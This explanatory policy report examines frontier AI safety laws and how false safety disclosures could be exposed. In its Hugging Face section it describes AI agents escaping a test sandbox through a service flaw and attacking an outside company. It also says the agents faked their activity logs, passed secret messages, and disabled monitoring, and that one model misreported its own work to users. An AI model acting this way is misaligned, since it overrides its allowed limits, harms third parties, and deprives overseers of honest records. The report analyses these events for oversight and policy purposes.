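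The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that companies break their commitments whenever these conflict with releasing a model. The group's purpose is to find such violations, so its list isn't a fair sample of how often companies keep their commitments. But anyone can open the system cards and check that the tiers are missing.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticises SB 53 because it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This is a little harsh, since the act requires summaries of results as well as plans. But the phrase fairly describes what OpenAI's legal framework has so far given readers on loss of control.

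### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. That edition changed some of the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive.

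The 2025 edition came out that December, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it is a baseline and can't show whether the law worked. The index measures how much a company discloses, not how damaging or truthful the disclosures are. A developer could raise its score by describing its energy use in detail, even if it never mentioned a failed safety test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED reports that it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, to get an accurate result. The models ran in a "sandbox", an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that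 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, agents also left one another secret messages inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their own activity logs.

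Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test several days later. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July. Since Hugging Face had already gone public, that announcement is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had noticed. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

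OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, although no law required it to. But it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked. As a result, their report describes the agents' behaviour in detail but does not show what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, which is what a prosecutor would most need to establish.

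### Did the attack meet SB 53's reporting threshold?

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The next table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in SB 53.

| Kind of incident | Does the attack on Hugging Face fit? |
|---|---|
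| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, causing death or injury | No, there were no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not. The agents' conduct fits, but nothing suggests more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
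| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes |

The state was therefore right about the first and third kinds and probably right about the second. The fourth is harder to dismiss, because agents that fake their own activity logs deceive their developer and undermine its monitoring.

The text of SB 53 on AGORA excludes deception only if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. It wanted the agents to attack a target inside the sandbox, and nobody had asked them to escape or to falsify their logs. The state could reply that a hacking test with the filters off encourages models to get around any controls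 they meet, including their developer's. But if courts accepted that argument, a developer could avoid the duty to report almost any escape that happened during a hacking test.

The last condition, that the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the state's best ground for its conclusion. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test and did nothing close to killing 50 people, but the condition concerns risk and doesn't require actual harm. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. Having said this publicly, OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a court that the attack revealed no increase in catastrophic risk.

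The timing may also explain the state's answer, since Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings and may not have known about the faked logs. But the Office of Emergency Services didn't change its position afterwards. In Mission Local's article of 9 September, a spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the fourth category.

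The missing report on the Hugging Face attack made little practical difference, because the state could read about the attack in the news. A missing report matters much more when no victim announces the incident. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If the fourth category excludes an attack by about 700 agents, few of those other incidents were probably reportable.

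Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to change SB 53. The change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely describes the Hugging Face attack. Ziosi also recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

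### Damaging findings that OpenAI published anyway

OpenAI has continued to publish bad news. On 1 September, shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

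Later that month OpenAI scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

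According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In November, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The findings about deception and supervision are better evidence than the Critical rating that OpenAI is willing to publish things that hurt it. The rating warns the public, but it also advertises a very powerful product, and some customers will want a model that can find flaws in well-protected systems. The other findings have much less marketing value, because no customer wants a model that lies about what it has done or switches off its own monitoring.

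On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI, accusing it of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His complaint cites both the October report and the November research. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a court to order the company to monitor its models, secure its testing environments and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause allows larger fines but doesn't provide for such court orders.

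OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI kept back, although a lawyer at a rival company could easily conclude from this case that publishing bad findings is a mistake. His office began a formal investigation in September and later served a subpoena for more information about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint describes OpenAI's response as "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown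 because OpenAI has not been transparent. If the court accepts that argument, a company that publishes nothing would not be safe either, at least once an incident has attracted the state's attention.

### Did the law cause this candour?

SB 53 probably did not cause most of this candour. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing worrying findings about biological weapons in the spring of 2025, before California passed the act. OpenAI's system cards have included results from its simulated hacking exercises since at least April 2025. The legislature acknowledged in the preamble to SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, although it added that some reported inconsistently or too little.

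Several of the most damaging disclosures also went beyond what SB 53 requires. The act requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI didn't have to explain why it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, which it treats as separate from its legal framework. The state said that the Hugging Face attack didn't need to be reported.

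Companies may have other reasons to be frank. Some of their researchers want to warn the public, and Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. A company with worried employees may expect a hidden finding to leak. It may also want to influence the next law, or to give its account of an incident before a victim such as Hugging Face can. The public record doesn't show how much any of these reasons influenced the companies.

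The law could still have had effects that are hard to see. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have stopped a developer from publishing a more reassuring document. Developers may also have sent the state confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally, through the channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

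OpenAI's legal framework covers the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine. One of them is loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. The European and Californian rules therefore seem to have led OpenAI to promise an assessment that it had not promised voluntarily, but its system cards omit the ratings that should have followed.

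## What would expose a false or empty safety document?

An independent audit, an inspection by the regulator, a report from an employee, or a rule that makes an executive sign for accuracy could expose a false or empty safety document. These checks catch different faults. For example, a laboratory that publishes a summary saying its model gives little help with biological weapons may never have run a proper trial, may have run one and suppressed the result, or may have described a worrying result misleadingly.

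### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different arrangement at 473 factories. The researchers ran it with the state's pollution regulator.

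Under the old arrangement, a factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the required samples. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. When independent engineers took readings at the same factories, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

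The researchers changed four things for about half the factories:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice what the other factories paid.
- Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones.

In the comparison group, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

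The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrank it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

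The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment, because the researchers introduced it together with the other changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay, for example, would do little if a factory could still bribe the auditor and nobody repeated the readings.

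Honest reports probably mattered to the factories because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but it was dropped from both laws.

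The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different firm next year if it dislikes this year's report. An auditor who wants to keep the contract therefore has some of the same reasons to be lenient that the auditors in Gujarat had.

SB 315 gives the auditor good access. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. These limits are sensible for instructions on making a pathogen, but they would make it harder to check an eighty-page report against a one-page summary.

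The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main section, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework and a ban on misleading statements. If the developer promised a trial with volunteers and skipped it, the auditor should notice. But if it promised only forty multiple-choice questions, the act doesn't tell the auditor to judge whether that test was good enough. An audit under California's SB 813 would have the same limit.

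Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state. The act entitles officials only to a redacted version, even on request. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so investigators could still seek it through a subpoena.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. An auditor can't assess its own work or use staff who worked for the audited company on the subject of the audit within the past year. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking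 or accepting one only during the audit.

AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but they must disclose any important gaps in what they were allowed to see. If the laboratory withheld the virologists' scores, the audit report would have to mention it. However, the act requires the auditor to give that report only to the laboratory.

| | Gujarat's new arrangement | SB 315 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
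| Must the company have an audit? | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer | Usually the company |
| What access does the auditor have? | Visits to take samples | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the company allows |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Engineers, who repeat a fifth of the readings | Nobody in particular | A state agency, which can investigate complaints |

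California's register resembles safeguards that had already failed in Gujarat. Under the old arrangement, auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules didn't stop widespread false reporting, probably because nobody regularly repeated the measurements.

Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat model without much new administration. SB 315 already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, so the state could collect auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Repeating a sample of the tests would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions within days, because a biology trial needs volunteers, virologists and the same version of the model. The state might instead rerun some of the automated tests and check the trial's original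 records. Choosing auditors at random would also achieve less if only three or four firms could do the work, since each would expect to audit the same developers again.

Some developers have promised closer scrutiny than these laws require. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An evaluator working inside the laboratory might notice before a release that nobody had arranged a biology trial, while an annual auditor might not find out until months later. But a company that makes a voluntary pledge can decide what the evaluators may examine, as OpenAI did when it let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

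### Inspection by the regulator

The European Commission has stronger powers to check developers' claims than the American states do. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office could ask for the full results of the biology trial and compare them with the Model Report. The comparison should expose a missing evaluation or a misleading summary. It should also expose a suppressed result if someone recorded it and the company answers honestly.

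Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents aren't enough to show whether the provider has complied, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

By running its own trial, the Office could find a danger that nobody at the laboratory suspected. The trial can't prove what the chief executive knew, but it could lead to evidence that does. If volunteers did well after the laboratory had claimed in its Model Report that they would not, officials would have good reason to demand the original records and question the staff who produced them.

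Both powers became available on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent requests for information that month. Because the Act requires the answers to be kept confidential, outsiders may learn little about them unless the Commission takes formal action. A request for documents also tests much less than an evaluation does, because a company that ran only a perfunctory test can still answer every question truthfully and hand over a complete file.

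The frontier AI laws in California and New York give neither state a comparable power to test a model. Their attorneys general can investigate and issue subpoenas, but they are more likely to do so after something has gone wrong, as California's did with OpenAI.

### Employees who speak up

If the laboratory reports its trial results by phone, auditors and officials may find no record of them. The virologists and the staff who took the calls would still know, so exposing the results may depend on one of them coming forward.

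Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees can be at least as useful as auditors and regulators. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that management did not reveal itself, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the main securities regulator 7%. Most of the employees whose names became known said they had been fired, pushed out or given much-reduced responsibilities.

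SB 53 offers some protection against this. Its new whistleblower protection covers only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That is narrower than the description by the Office of the Governor of California (2025), which said the act protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models.

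Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't punish the employee for the report or use a contract to prevent it. The act doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

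Critics object that many people who might notice a danger don't qualify. The laboratory's two biologists would probably be covered if they worked on its safety team, but probably not if they worked on a drug discovery tool and had tried the new model out of curiosity. The outside virologists would have trouble too, because they are contractors rather than employees.

Employees outside the safety team can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which generally protects workers who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager. If the laboratory's framework promised a biology trial and the company skipped it, a drug-discovery biologist could report the breach under that section. But if the framework never promised a trial, skipping it may be legal, and section 1102.5 might not protect a biologist who reported the danger.

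A narrow definition could spare investigators from wasting time on many mistaken reports, because someone who works on safety can judge a danger better than a colleague who has had one alarming conversation with a model. But the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes wild guesses. A report to the attorney general also doesn't convict anyone, and officials can ask the safety team whether it makes sense.

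Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a covered employee. It lets covered employees report through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, while everyone else must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The EU whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, is broader. It can protect contractors, former staff and job applicants, although an American virologist might have trouble using it against an American company.

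None of these laws pays whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered. In industries without such rewards, employees exposed 14%. A reward might matter even more to an AI researcher who could lose valuable shares by speaking out. It could also encourage weak claims, so a legislature might pay only when a report leads to a penalty. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, even a third of the penalty would be small compared with many researchers' pay.

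### What a signature can bring out

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign its financial reports and certify that, to their knowledge, the reports contain no materially false statements. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them and have evaluated how well those controls work. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements can go to prison for up to 20 years.

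SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't require the chief executive to certify a safety document in this way. If they did, she could no longer say she had left the biology section to others without reading it. She would also have to explain how she expected bad news to reach her.

The prosecution of HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, shows the uses and limits of requiring executives to sign the accounts. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had greatly overstated its profits. One of its finance chiefs, Weston Smith, testified that he at first refused to sign the accounts after the new law passed. He gave in, but went to the authorities some months later. Having to sign seems to have put pressure on Smith, who already knew about the fraud. Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded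 guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Research on certification is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found that share prices reacted little when large companies first certified their accounts in 2002, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. But Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that bank shares rose after certification. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their accounts and had underlying weaknesses in their financial controls. Only a minority had admitted those weaknesses when the errors occurred, although the law required management to report on them.

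Executives have also learned to protect themselves by collecting signatures from their subordinates. Before signing a report, a finance chief may ask dozens of managers to certify their own parts of it. The laboratory's chief executive could do the same by asking each department head to sign a form that says, "I am not aware of any material safety problem." If the head of biology had never commissioned a trial, he and the chief executive might both sign with a clear conscience without having learned anything about the model.

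Another form could reveal more by asking the head of biology to list each main risk, the test his team ran, the result, and any objection from staff. Unless he lied, he would have to write "no trial" or mention the two biologists. The chief executive would receive this information before the release, and a prosecutor could later prove that she had. So a signature is most useful when the person signing has to describe what the company did to find out about the risks, because a statement about what the signatory knows mostly rewards those who know little.

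### Matching the check to the fault

The next table shows how the checks apply to the laboratory's reassuring summary if the auditors and officials are competent and the certification rule takes the more demanding form.

| Check | The laboratory never ran a proper trial | It suppressed a bad result | It summarised a bad result misleadingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under SB 315 | Catches it only if the framework promised a trial | Likely to catch it if a record exists | Likely to catch it |
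| Document request under Article 91 | Catches a missing evaluation more easily than a weak one | Catches it if a record exists and the company hands it over | Likely to catch it |
| Model evaluation under Article 92 | Can find the danger itself | Can show that the danger exists, but not that anyone hid it | Can show that the summary's conclusion is wrong |
| Report from an employee | Catches it if someone suspects the danger and is willing to speak | Can catch it even if nobody wrote the result down | Catches it if someone has seen the full result |
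| Executive's certification | Makes the gap visible, unless a subordinate lies | Raises the risk of hiding it, but may not reveal it | Raises the risk of misleading people, but may not reveal it |

A perfunctory test that nobody at the laboratory doubts is the hardest fault to catch. The auditor would find that the company kept its promises, the documents would be consistent, no employee would have anything to report, and the executive could truthfully describe the forty questions. An expert might object from that description that the test was too weak, but only someone who ran a better test could show that it had missed a real danger. Of the laws compared here, only the AI Act lets a regulator run one.
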